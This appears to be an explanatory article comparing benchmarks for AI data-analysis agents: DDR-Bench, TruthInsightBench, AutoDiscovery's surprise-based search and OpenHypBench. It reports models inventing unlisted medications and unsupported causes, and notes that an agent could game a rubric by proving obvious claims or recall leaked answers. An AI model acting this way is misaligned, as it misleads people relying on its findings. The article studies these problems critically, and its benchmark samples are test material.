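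The agent can in principle take unlimited turns, but the researchers stopped a few runs at 100 turns because models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6 got stuck debugging the same code. In a blog post, Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the task as lasting up to N rounds, and the code that Liu and colleagues published has a preset maximum. The limit probably made little difference to the results, since only a few runs reached it.

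### From written records to a checklist

DDR-Bench has three databases, and each one divides into a part that the agent can search and a part that supplies the facts.

| Database | What the agent can search | Where the facts come from | Entities | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | Hospital and intensive-care tables | Clinical notes | 100 patients | 774 |
| Sensor data (GLOBEM) | Daily records of movement, sleep, location and phone use | Surveys of wellbeing | 91 people | 435 |
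| Company filings (10-K annual reports) | Figures from the financial statements | Written sections of the reports | 100 companies | 849 |

GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, extracted facts from the notes and annual reports, and each fact became a question with a reference answer. For the sensor data, the researchers built the three-option questions by comparing each person's survey responses before and after the study period, such as those about depressive symptoms. More than 50 experts then screened the facts to confirm that an analyst could reasonably infer each one from the searchable data. The final checklist has 2,058 facts for 291 entities, or about seven per entity.

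The published sample for one patient includes her sex, her allergies to shrimp and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron, several procedures, and a stomach cancer that had spread to an ovary. Every fact counts equally, so an agent scores as much for noting that she is female as for finding the cancer.

Some of these facts look hard to find in the tables. One is that the cancer was the signet-ring type, but the diagnosis codes in hospital records usually specify where a cancer began, not what kind of cells it contains. If the experts who screened the facts were too lenient, the checklist includes some that no agent could find. That could help explain why the best models found only about a third of the hospital facts, and why Qwen3-Next found only 27% even with a separate query for each fact. Testing human analysts on the same tables would show how high a score is realistic.

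The sample for the utility American Electric Power has a different problem, which is that its answers overlap. Two of the ten attribute higher earnings in 2024 partly to favourable tax rulings and decisions on electricity rates, and a third attributes better profit margins to similar one-off benefits. An agent that discovers this once could earn credit three times, so the 2,058 facts represent fewer than 2,058 separate discoveries.

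### How the checker awards credit

For the hospital and company data, GPT-5 mini also serves as the checker. It receives the agent's findings, a question from the checklist and the reference answer. It then decides whether the findings support the answer, contradict it or contain too little information, and identifies the notes it relied on. The score is the share of facts that the findings support:

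accuracy = supported facts / listed facts.

For the sensor data, GPT-5 mini answers each three-option question using only the agent's findings, and a program compares the answer with the survey result.

Accuracy here measures recall, so it doesn't reflect how many of the agent's own statements were true. A finding that contradicts a listed fact scores zero, the same as omitting that fact, and a false statement about anything else doesn't lower the score. An agent could therefore score well with a long and partly wrong report.

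The marking appears reliable. Liu and colleagues repeated it five times on about 10% of the data, and the standard deviation of the scores was less than 5% of their mean. They also compared the checker's verdicts with human ones on the hospital and company facts. The macro F1 score, which balances false credits against missed ones and averages over the types of verdict, ranged from 89.9% to 94.0%. When the checker was wrong, it was often too strict, giving no credit because a finding left out a specific number. The published scores may therefore be slightly too low, and gaps of a point or two between models are weak evidence that one is better.

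### A sudden change on day 28

In a published run on the sensor data, an agent examined one person's records over 92 days. After about 20 turns, it wrote a program that combined several files and found an abrupt change on 30 April 2018, the 28th day. The person's average number of phone unlocks rose from 34 a day to 102, daily screen time rose from 88 minutes to 205, and the distance travelled roughly tripled. The first phone use of the day moved from about 7:14 in the morning to 1:38, which suggests the person was often awake after midnight. A few turns later, the agent stopped and reported a "clinically meaningful" transformation in the person's behaviour.

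Finding this change earns no credit by itself, because the checklist contains only survey results. In the published sample of a sensor checklist, the person gave and received more emotional support during the study, but their depression and anxiety got worse and their social adaptation stayed about the same. The checker has to infer answers like these from the agent's findings, but more travel and late-night phone use could accompany either an improvement or a decline, and one aspect of wellbeing can improve while another declines.

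Liu and colleagues chose these questions to test whether a model can infer a state of mind from behaviour. But a low score could mean either that the agent investigated badly or that the data did not contain the answer. This run may also have been less open than the benchmark's description suggests. The agent began by offering to "analyze how user behavior patterns change over time", so its prompt may have mentioned change, the subject of the checklist.

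### Results from early 2026

Liu and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for step notes and final reports, and average it in two ways, over entities and over facts. Across three databases, this gives 12 figures for each model, and the overall score is their mean. The table shows the average for each database.

| Model | Hospital records | Sensor data | Company filings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
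| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 39.5 | 69.2 | 47.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 49.3 | 38.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 37.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.0 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 36.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 25.00 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 7.7 | 22.7 | 6.5 | 12.30 |

Claude was the only model with an overall score above 40%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that its agentic abilities put it ahead of models that match it on most other benchmarks. But most of its lead comes from the company filings. Without them, Claude would average 37.0% and GPT-5.2 34.1%. GPT-5.1's final reports on patients included slightly more of the facts than Claude's, 33.6% against 33.0%.

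The score also depends on whether the checklist is applied to a model's step notes or its final report. On the company filings, Claude's step notes contained 77% of the facts and its final reports 61%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure dropped from 61% to 38%, so its reports left out much of what it had found. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 38% to 45%. The step notes are the place to look for how well a model explores, but a manager who reads only the reports would find GPT-5.1 more useful than DeepSeek-V3.2.

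The sensor scores are the least informative, because Claude's 39.5% is only a little above the 33% expected from guessing. An agent could even score above 33% by always implying the same answer, if that answer is correct more often than the other two. The weakest models scored well below 33%, which would not happen if the checker, GPT-5 mini, picked at random. When the findings were thin, it must have declined to answer or favoured answers that were usually wrong.

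A standard correction rescales the score so that guessing earns zero:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

This reduces Claude's 39.5% to about 9% and GPT-5.2's 38.4% to about 8%. The uncorrected scores still make up a third of the overall average. For the lowest-scoring model, they supply more than 60% of its 12.30 total, even though it did worse than chance on those questions.

### Newer models

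As of March 2026, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was still in first place on DDR-Bench's public results page, *Framework Overview*. Later papers have tested newer models, but mainly on the company filings, whose database and checklist are public. The medical and sensor data require special access. *EvoOntology*, a September 2026 paper on helping agents understand databases, used only the filings.

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*. They average the results for step notes and final reports on the filings, and compare the averaged results with the original ones.

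| Model | Step notes and reports | Final reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original result) | 69.10 | 60.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.60 | 59.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.55 | 58.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.69 | 52.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (original result) | 49.12 | 38.15 |
| GPT-5.2 (original result) | 42.99 | 41.09 |

The newer DeepSeek and GPT models did much better than their predecessors, especially in their final reports. None of the newer models matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 was 12 points behind it. The scaffolds were different, so this gap doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is a worse investigator. Wang and colleagues had their agents work through a command line and limited the number of turns. Fewer turns mean fewer step notes, which account for most of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the best newer models. In final reports, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and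 GPT-5.6 Sol came within two points of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How the agents searched

Liu and colleagues also measure how each agent moved through the database. *Coverage* is the share of all the fields in the database that the agent accessed. *Normalised exploration entropy* measures how evenly it spread its attention over the fields it used. If it accessed n different fields, and pᵢ is the share of accesses that went to field i,

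H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

normalised entropy = H / log₂ n.

The divisor, log₂ n, is the highest value H can reach with n fields. The result is 1 if the agent used every field equally often and close to 0 if it used one field almost exclusively.

Suppose an agent accesses four fields 8, 4, 2 and 2 times. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75.

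Dividing by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives 0.875.

Because n counts only the fields the agent accessed, entropy doesn't account for the fields the agent ignored. If the agent had skipped the last two fields, its entropy would have risen to 0.918, even though it would have explored less. An agent that accessed two fields once each would score a perfect 1, as would one that accessed 300 fields equally often. Entropy is therefore meaningful only alongside coverage.

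On the hospital and company data, the agents scored best when neither measure was extreme. Claude and GPT-5.2 searched similarly from case to case, while GLM-4.6 varied widely. Qwen and Gemini models tended to access few fields, each about equally often, so their searches were neither broad nor focused. Liu and colleagues interpret the balanced pattern as a sign that strong models follow an implicit plan. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and some records may be easier both to search in a balanced way and to score well on.

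The timing of discoveries follows a similar pattern. Accuracy usually rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Claude, GLM and DeepSeek started their rapid improvement later than other models but reached higher scores. Their late queries often tested a specific hypothesis and returned a short result, such as yes or no. Some other models stopped while they could still have improved.

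To study the decision to stop, Liu and colleagues cut Qwen models' trajectories off at different points and calculated how likely the model was to begin its closing message there. For N closing tokens t₁ to t_N, the measure is the average log-probability,

(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier closing tokens, trajectory so far).

This rose steadily as the investigation went on for the Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next models, but fluctuated for the older Qwen2.5 models. Liu and colleagues describe the rise as growing confidence that the model can write a complete report.

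That confidence may be misplaced. Qwen3-Next had the highest and steadiest values, yet its step notes missed more than half of the facts about companies and more than 80% of those about patients. To test whether it stopped at the right time, evaluators could make it continue after its closing message and count how many more facts it finds.

### Why agents missed facts

Liu and colleagues traced 58% of missed facts to insufficient exploration. They estimated this from a sample of 206, so the true share could plausibly be from 51% to 65%. Agents failed to reach the relevant tables or fields mainly because they stopped too early.

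The other failures depended on the model's strength. Stronger models often drew conclusions that the data did not fully support. Weaker ones got stuck on missing values or kept trying to fix the same broken code. Some models misread results, such as by taking a downward trend for an upward one. The researchers sampled errors from all the models, so the weaker models, which missed more facts, probably influenced these proportions strongly.

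In the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy by less than 3%, and versions that could handle longer inputs did not consistently do better. One might expect both changes, as well as more reasoning, to help if insufficient exploration is the main problem. Newer Qwen models with only 3 or 4 billion active parameters explored for more turns on the hospital and company data, which Liu and colleagues attribute to training that emphasises reasoning and agentic work. That explanation is plausible, but successive generations differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

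They tested the other two ideas on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. In one version, the model had a larger reasoning budget. In the other, it kept a running summary of its work and saw only the most recent turns in full. Each cell gives the percentage of facts in the step notes, followed by the percentage in the final reports.

| Version | Hospital records | Sensor data | Company filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8 / 20.8 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 45.6 / 31.1 |
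| Longer reasoning | 16.7 / 20.7 | 36.8 / 33.1 | 36.4 / 37.3 |
| Memory | 15.6 / 14.3 | 35.9 / 35.9 | 37.3 / 25.2 |

Longer reasoning made almost no difference on the hospital records. On the company filings, it cut the average run from 28 turns to 12. The step notes in these shorter runs contained fewer facts, but the final reports contained more. This again suggests that step-note scores partly reflect how many notes an agent writes. Memory improved the final reports on sensor data, where scores are close to chance, but made them worse on the other two databases.

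More elaborate scaffolds did not help much either. Liu and colleagues added planning, memory or a team of agents to three models on each of the three databases, for 27 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 25 and rose only when two of the models used planning on the company filings. GPT-5 mini's score on the hospital records dropped from 28.8% to 12.7% with a team of agents.

Scaffolds may still be useful despite these results. Wang and colleagues gave four newer models a small library of written advice on data analysis and charts, distilled from earlier runs on other tasks. Each model's score on the filings rose by 1.2 to 5.5 points. In the fictional murder cases, changing the scaffold more than doubled how thoroughly the same model examined the suspects. Liu and colleagues tried general scaffold designs, and suggest that these may have led agents to stop too soon.

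### Could agents score from memory?

A model trained on text about a famous company could report true facts about it without finding them in the data. To see how often this happened, Liu and colleagues checked 1,850 findings from ten models for statements that were true but did not follow from the data the model had accessed. They call these statements hallucinations, although the word usually refers to false ones.

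They state that the rate was zero for most models and below 5% for the rest, but their published figures are higher. Of the 30 rates (ten models on three databases), 12 are zero and eight are above 5%. MiniMax-M2 has the highest, at 9.1% on the hospital records, and Claude's rate there is 6.2%. No model averages zero across the three databases, and two average more than 5%. These rates are still too low for memory to explain most of the scores.

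Liu and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a model's hallucination rate and its accuracy. This is weak evidence, because with only ten models, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant.

When a query returned only part of a patient's medication list, models sometimes added, from memory, other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition, which could be dangerous in practice. In the company data, models often attributed a financial change to a real event, such as an acquisition, that did not appear in the figures. Liu and colleagues write that such outside knowledge earns no extra credit. That is hard to reconcile with the American Electric Power sample, whose answers attribute higher earnings to tax rulings. An agent that remembered the rulings from news coverage could apparently earn credit without finding any sign of them in the accounts.

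The risk is likely to grow. Liu and colleagues argue that the benchmark resists leaks because it contains no data in question-and-answer form. But their public code repository now includes the company checklist as a file of questions and answers, and they have also released the agents' trajectories. A future model could learn both in training. Even without the questions in its prompt, it might then recall the answers from a company's name alone.

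### Findings outside the checklist

The checklist, like an answer key taken from a published study, can contain only what somebody wrote down. If a patient's kidney function fell after every course of a drug and none of the doctors noticed, an agent that found the pattern would get no credit, even though the pattern might be the most valuable finding in the record.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no checklist can list every valid finding, and they ran a second study to see whether this distorts the results. For each model and entity, they collected the step notes that had not earned credit for any listed fact. They then had GPT-5 mini compare two models' leftover notes about the same patient, person or company and pick the more useful set or declare a tie. They hid which models had written the notes and randomised the order.

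They combined the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each competitor a strength s, such that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by checklist accuracy on all three databases, especially among the best models. The number and length of the leftover notes did not systematically explain the remaining differences. Liu and colleagues conclude that the checklist does not systematically undervalue models that look at things not on it.

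This is reasonable evidence that the low-scoring models were not making many discoveries that the checklist missed. It is weaker as independent confirmation of the ranking, because GPT-5 mini extracted most of the facts, checked the findings against them and judged the leftover notes. If GPT-5 mini tends to favour certain kinds of information, such as named procedures, that preference could influence both rankings and make them agree. The experts' screening might not correct this, since they checked whether each fact could be inferred, not whether GPT-5 mini had picked the most important ones. GPT-5 mini was also one of the models tested, and ranked seventh overall. Repeating the study with a judge from another company, or with doctors and financial analysts as judges, would be a simple test for this bias.

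The novelty judge also could not check whether the leftover notes were true, because it saw only the notes and not the database. For the hospital data, it had to consider whether the notes would help with diagnosis or treatment, so a false claim that a drug was damaging a patient's kidneys would look as useful as a true one.

Lin and Tang (2026), in *MM-ReportBench*, a benchmark for reports with charts, handle new findings more strictly. A claim counts as new if it differs enough in wording and meaning from every point on the reference list. An LLM judge then assesses whether it is non-trivial, useful and consistent with the source tables. To discourage padding, they multiply the novelty score by

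min(1, 5/k),

where k is the number of new claims. A report with five new claims keeps its full score, while one with 20 keeps only a quarter. The penalty would be too harsh for a long investigation that really did make 20 discoveries, but checking each claim against the data fills the most important gap in the DDR-Bench study. Their tasks do specify the subject of the report, however, so the agent has less to decide for itself.

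*Searching for What Matters*, an October 2026 paper on finding hypotheses in large datasets, makes the broader objection that benchmarks with predefined targets do not directly evaluate well-supported proposals outside those targets. The novelty study only partly answers this objection, because it ranks whole collections of leftover notes and does not credit individual findings. To credit the agent that noticed the kidney damage, a grader would have to check the claim against the patient's laboratory results.

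## Can findings be scored without an answer key?

Checking the laboratory results would show whether the kidney claim is accurate, but the grader would still have to decide how much credit it deserves. A longer answer key cannot settle this for unexpected findings, because nobody can list a finding before someone has made it.

Researchers have tried two ways to score findings without an answer key. One is to grade the evidence for the agent's claims, and the other is to measure how much a result changes a model's prior beliefs.

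### Grading the evidence

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) took the first approach. Each of its 40 tasks, which cover ten scientific fields, is based on a different peer-reviewed study. The agent receives the study's raw data, a description of the variables and experimental conditions, and a research goal worded to avoid suggesting a result. It does not see the study's identity, conclusions or methods, or the marking scheme.

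The original study mainly serves to confirm that the data contain something to find. Yang and colleagues accepted a study only if they could reproduce at least two of its main results from the data alone. The data also had to include repeats, controls or varied conditions so an agent could test its own claims.

An LLM judge, GLM-5.1, scores every claim in the agent's report using 29 items in six groups. The table's last column gives the range of average scores for the four agents that Yang and colleagues tested.

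| Group | What the judge looks for | Items | Maximum points | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | A traceable path from the data through the agent's results to the claim | 8 | 45 | 35.2–36.3 |
| Robustness | The claim survives reruns, different samples and different methods | 5 | 15 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Controls | Tests that rule out simpler or competing explanations | 5 | 15 | 1.7–2.4 |
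| Generalisation | The claim holds on independent data | 4 | 10 | Below 0.1 |
| Novelty | The claim comes from the data and adds to earlier literature | 2 | 10 | 8.3–8.7 |
| Falsifiability | A specific future test that could overturn the claim | 5 | 5 | 1.4–1.7 |

Each item earns full, half or no credit, and the weighted total is the claim's quality score, from 0 to 100. An agent gets no credit for robustness or controls by recommending a test that it did not run. A program then combines the claims into a score for the task:

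task score = 0.6 × S₁ + 0.2 × S₂ + yield bonus + coverage bonus − penalty,

where S₁ and S₂ are the quality scores of the two best distinct claims. The yield bonus gives up to 10 points for having several claims that score at least 40. The coverage bonus gives up to 10 for matching two hidden findings from the original study. The penalty takes off 5 points, up to a total of 10, for each claim that clearly contradicts the agent's own results or a recalculation.

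If an agent's best two claims score 60 and 45, two more score above 40, and one claim fully matches a hidden finding, its task score is 36 + 9 + 10 + 5 = 60.

### Claims without controls

The four agents were different scaffolds around one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Code averaged 60.3, OpenScience 59.0, Codex CLI 58.8 and DeepSeek Harness 58.4, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The choice of scaffold made little difference, as with the two general-purpose agents in the fictional murder cases.

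The agents kept good records of their analyses but seldom tried to prove themselves wrong. They rarely checked whether a simpler explanation would do, or whether the same analysis would also "find" an effect in data that contained none. Such checks matter in one chemistry task, where the curves contain extreme spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from the method used to fill in values between measurements. An agent can test this by trying a different method. The four agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task.

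The near-zero score for generalisation is partly due to the benchmark's design. Some tasks supply only one block of data, with no natural second source to test a claim on. Half of the 10 points also require proof that the agent fixed its criteria in advance and kept the validation data out of its search, which an agent cannot provide in a single continuous session. But Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely set data aside even when they could have, which the researchers consider the most important cause.

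They conclude that the bottleneck is scientific judgement rather than coding, and that "genuine scientific discovery remains out of reach", but their evidence supports a much narrower conclusion. They ran each agent once per task, on one mid-range model with its reasoning mode switched off, and have not yet compared the judge's marks with those of human experts. The agents also did not know what the judge was looking for, so an agent that could run an excellent control when asked, but did not think to, would score as badly as one that did not know how. That is reasonable in a test of investigative agency, because scientists have to think of controls themselves, but a low score does not show that the model lacks the skill.

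### Is a neutral goal still a goal?

A neutral goal gives the agent less information than the prompts in benchmarks built around a target study, but it still specifies the field and phenomenon to study. Yang and colleagues describe a physics task in which the agent must establish whether an apparent slowdown in synthetic networks also occurs in real ones. The agent is given this research question without the answer, and decides which claims to make and how to test them.

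The scores suggest that the goals and data often lead agents towards the original result. Claude Code scored 60.3 points, of which 44.6 came from its two best claims and the other 15.7 from bonuses, less any penalties. The yield bonus is worth at most 10 points, so Claude Code must have earned at least 5.7 of the 10 points for matching the hidden findings. The same calculation gives at least 4.7 for each of the other agents.

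This may be because the goal pointed to the finding, the data contain one obvious pattern, or the model read the study during training, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out. Whatever the reason, the coverage bonus brings back a small answer key. An agent with equally good evidence for two different findings would score up to 10 points lower. Yang and colleagues report that removing both bonuses leaves the order of the agents unchanged, but the agents' scores are too close for the order to mean much.

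### Measuring surprise

Even a neutral goal is absent from the system that Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built to explore datasets. AutoDiscovery receives a dataset, a description of it and a limit on the number of experiments. It looks for results that change a language model's mind, on the theory that these are more likely to be discoveries than results the model already expected. For each hypothesis, it does the following:

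1. A language model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis that predicts the result.
2. The system asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, before any evidence is available. The answers can differ because the model generates each one with some randomness. Let k₁ be the number of times it answers "true".
3. The model writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data.
4. The system asks the same question another n times, now with the results in the prompt. Let k₂ be the number of "true" answers this time.
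5. A program calculates how far the belief has moved.

Agarwal and colleagues represent each belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. The belief before the experiment is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior:

prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁),

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂).

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves,

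surprise = ∫ posterior(θ) × ln[posterior(θ) / prior(θ)] dθ,

where θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. It is 0 if the curves are identical and grows as they move apart. In the original version, a result counts as a surprising discovery only if the mean belief also reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model changes from leaning one way to leaning the other.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a common drug damages patients' kidneys. Out of n = 30 responses, the number Agarwal and colleagues used with GPT-4o, the model answers "true" 6 times before the experiment and 27 times after it. The prior is Beta(7, 25), with a mean of 0.22, and the posterior is Beta(34, 28), with a mean of 0.55. The divergence is about 7.6, and the result counts as surprising because the mean has crossed 0.5. If the model had answered "true" only 20 times after the experiment, the mean would have risen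 to 0.44 and the result would not have counted as surprising.

The posterior includes the first round of answers because models give up their earlier beliefs too easily. GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its second-round answers alone gave a belief of 0.51. Combining the two rounds gave 0.74.

The cut-off at 0.5 can count a small change in belief as a surprise and miss a much larger one. Going from 14 "true" answers to 16 moves a model's mean only from 0.47 to 0.50 but counts as a surprise, while going from none to 29 moves it from 0.03 to 0.48 and doesn't. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that depends on the size of the change in the mean. They also let the model choose from five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely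 true", because yes-or-no answers exaggerate moderate beliefs.

### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery uses these results to decide what to test next. It arranges the hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one and the model sees the experiments along that branch. A method called Monte Carlo tree search then balances branches that have produced surprises against those it has hardly tried. It gives each branch the score

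surprises / N + C × √(2 ln N_parent / N),

where N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to the point it grows from, and C controls how strongly the search favours less explored branches.

Suppose C is 1 and a point in the tree has had 24 visits. One of its branches has produced 6 surprises in 20 visits and another has produced 1 in 4. The first scores 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86, and the second scores 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51. The search picks the second, although its success rate is slightly lower, because four visits give little evidence of what it might contain.

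Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It produced 5% to 29% more surprising discoveries than the competing search methods and came first on 17 of the datasets. All the methods used the same agent and the same measure of surprise, so this is good evidence that tree search finds more surprising discoveries, but it cannot show that those discoveries are worth finding. The advantage may depend on the model, because a simpler search that always followed the best branch did equally well with OpenAI's o4-mini.

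### Do the surprises also surprise people?

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether Bayesian surprise, which measures a change in the model's belief, matches human surprise. They showed more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets to people with master's degrees or doctorates in scientific and technical fields. Of the discoveries that AutoDiscovery made using Bayesian surprise, 67% also surprised the raters, compared with between 11% and 21% when the search instead used the model's own judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

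Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but they recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and some knew little about the subject. The raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Those most familiar with the subject gave a similar result, 62%.

In the survey, raters estimated how likely the hypothesis was to be true, not whether the result was surprising. A result therefore appears to have counted as a surprise when it disagreed with the rater's belief. If the system's analysis was wrong, a rater who correctly doubted the hypothesis would have counted as surprised.

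The raters also did not find the surprising discoveries more valuable. Their average ratings were between 0.73 and 0.76 for interest and between 0.78 and 0.80 for usefulness, whichever of the four measures had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search, but the ratings could also mean that surprise has little to do with either.

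Some individual discoveries have held up. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where several of the researchers work, offers AutoDiscovery as an online tool. Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes how the economist Sanchaita Hazra, who had been comparing how people edited human and AI writing, used it on data about how academics edit AI-written abstracts. AutoDiscovery found that authors with doctorates changed the abstracts substantially more than authors with lower degrees did, and Hazra later confirmed this independently. A benchmark with an answer key based on her original question would have given no credit for this finding. But Ai2 chose the case to promote its tool, so it doesn't show how common such findings are.

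### When surprise comes from ignorance

A result can register as surprising because the model had little information about the subject. In another case from Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), the system found that breast tumours with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in another gene, TP53, than chance would predict. The model's belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. A belief of 0.50 leans neither way, so the evidence did not overturn an earlier belief. Any clear result on a subject where the model starts at 0.50 would register in the same way, including a result that specialists have known for years.

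The original version of AutoDiscovery also left out earlier experiments when it asked for the model's prior belief, so a hypothesis that followed from a previous discovery could count as a new surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell by 37%, from 85 to 53. This is a net figure, because the extra information removed more than half of the original surprises but also created some new ones.

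Human experts also found this problem, though less often, judging that earlier findings would have helped to predict 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Recalculating the surprises makes the count more accurate, but changing the search's reward in the same way did not produce more new discoveries. To get more, the researchers also had to filter out hypotheses that earlier results already implied and favour those least like the ones already tested. With these changes and near-duplicates removed, the search found about 31% more surprises by the stricter measure.

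### When surprise comes from an error

Mistakes are often surprising too. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that an automated system that tests many hypotheses against one fixed threshold can report far more false findings than intended. Searching for surprises makes this worse because it favours positive results for hypotheses that seemed unlikely.

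Suppose a model doubts 500 hypotheses and is right about all but 10. A statistical test that detects 80% of true effects, and wrongly reports an effect in 5% of the other cases, will find 8 real effects and about 25 false ones. About three quarters of these surprising results will be errors. The numbers are invented, but in general, the more often a model's doubts are correct, the larger the share of its surprising positive results that will be errors.

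In many of AutoDiscovery's surprises, the model instead predicts a relationship that the data then seem not to support. These surprises can also be errors. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, the agent analysed data from 80 brain donors and found no significant evidence that education changed the link between the stage of Alzheimer's disease and mental ability. The software warned that the variables might overlap too strongly to separate. A result like this may mean that there is no effect, or that 80 people are too few to detect it.

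Agarwal and colleagues had two annotators review 175 experiments on one dataset, and the annotators judged about 98% to be valid tests that the code had carried out faithfully. Simple programming errors are therefore unlikely to explain most surprises, at least on that dataset. But code can carry out a plan faithfully and still produce a misleading result. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a hypothesis about partisan rhetoric that seemed predictive until the analysis accounted for the legislative session. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the relationship reversed.

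### The same finding under both methods

The table uses the imagined kidney finding to show what each method rewards. "One comparison" means the agent compared patients before and after taking the drug, documented its work perfectly and ran no further tests. The rubric scores are the maximum quality scores for a single claim in *TruthInsightBench*, and the surprise column uses AutoDiscovery's original rule.

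| The finding | Highest rubric score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The drug damages kidneys, which nobody knew; one comparison | 60 | High |
| The same claim and comparison, but a second drug given at the same time did the damage | 60 | High |
| The drug damages kidneys, which nobody knew; the agent ruled out the second drug and confirmed the result at another hospital | 100 | High |
| The drug damages kidneys, as every doctor knows; equally thorough tests | 94 | None |

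The first two rows are identical because the agent has the same evidence in both cases. Neither method can distinguish the true claim from the false one until somebody considers the second drug. The rubric at least withholds 15 points until the agent runs controls. AutoDiscovery gives the agent no such incentive, and its search could even favour the weaker analysis, because if the agent accounted for the second drug and the effect disappeared, the model would return to its original belief and there would be no surprise to reward.

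The breast cancer result needs the same kind of control. Ai2 suggests that the two mutations may have the same effect, or that cells with both may not survive. But if one type of breast cancer tends to have PIK3CA mutations and another tends to have TP53 mutations, the two would rarely occur together even if neither affected the other. A reader can't tell from the belief of 0.82 whether anyone has checked for this.

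The rubric's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that only 6 of its 100 points depend on whether the claim adds anything to existing knowledge. "Patients on dialysis have poor kidney function" could score 94 if the agent tested it thoroughly. Even without any robustness tests or controls, an obvious claim would score 49 if it were perfectly documented, and would also count towards the yield bonus. The average claim in Yang and colleagues' study scored about 50. An agent that learned the marking scheme could therefore score well by carefully proving obvious claims.

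Scoring findings by surprise filters out platitudes, but it also filters out some findings that matter. Suppose the drug's effect on kidneys is well known, but one patient's doctors haven't noticed that it is happening to her. This may be the most useful fact in her record, but it wouldn't count as surprising because the model would already predict it. The rubric would credit the finding, but no more than an equally well-tested fact of no consequence, so neither method measures importance. DDR-Bench's novelty study came closer by comparing how useful findings were, but its judge couldn't check whether they were true.

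Researchers could combine the two methods, using surprise to choose which results to examine and a rubric for evidence to decide which to believe. They already use AutoDiscovery in roughly this way. Kelly Paulson's team at the Swedish Cancer Institute is testing the tool's suggestions about melanoma and breast cancer in follow-up studies.

### Testing claims in a simulated world

In a simulation, a grader can check directly whether a claim is true. *Searching for What Matters* introduces a benchmark called OpenHypBench, in which a hidden causal model generates all the data. The agent gets a table of at least a million rows and an outcome to explain, such as whether customers leave. When it claims that one variable affects the outcome, the evaluator changes that variable in the causal model and checks whether the outcome changes. A correct claim therefore counts towards precision, the share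 of an agent's claims that are right, even if it isn't among the 351 effects the designers planted. Recall still depends on the list of planted effects.

This provides an independent test of AutoDiscovery. All three systems in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and HypAgent is the researchers' own.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 |
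| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 |

AutoDiscovery found almost as many of the planted effects as Claude Code did, but about four in five of its claims failed. *Searching for What Matters* suggests that a search for surprise may select an unexpected association over a real but unsurprising cause. The figures fit that explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the surprise measure. The marking is also strict, because a claim fails if it misstates the size of the effect by more than 10%. AutoDiscovery's designers built it to find patterns that the data support, whether or not they are causal. A failed claim may therefore be partly right.

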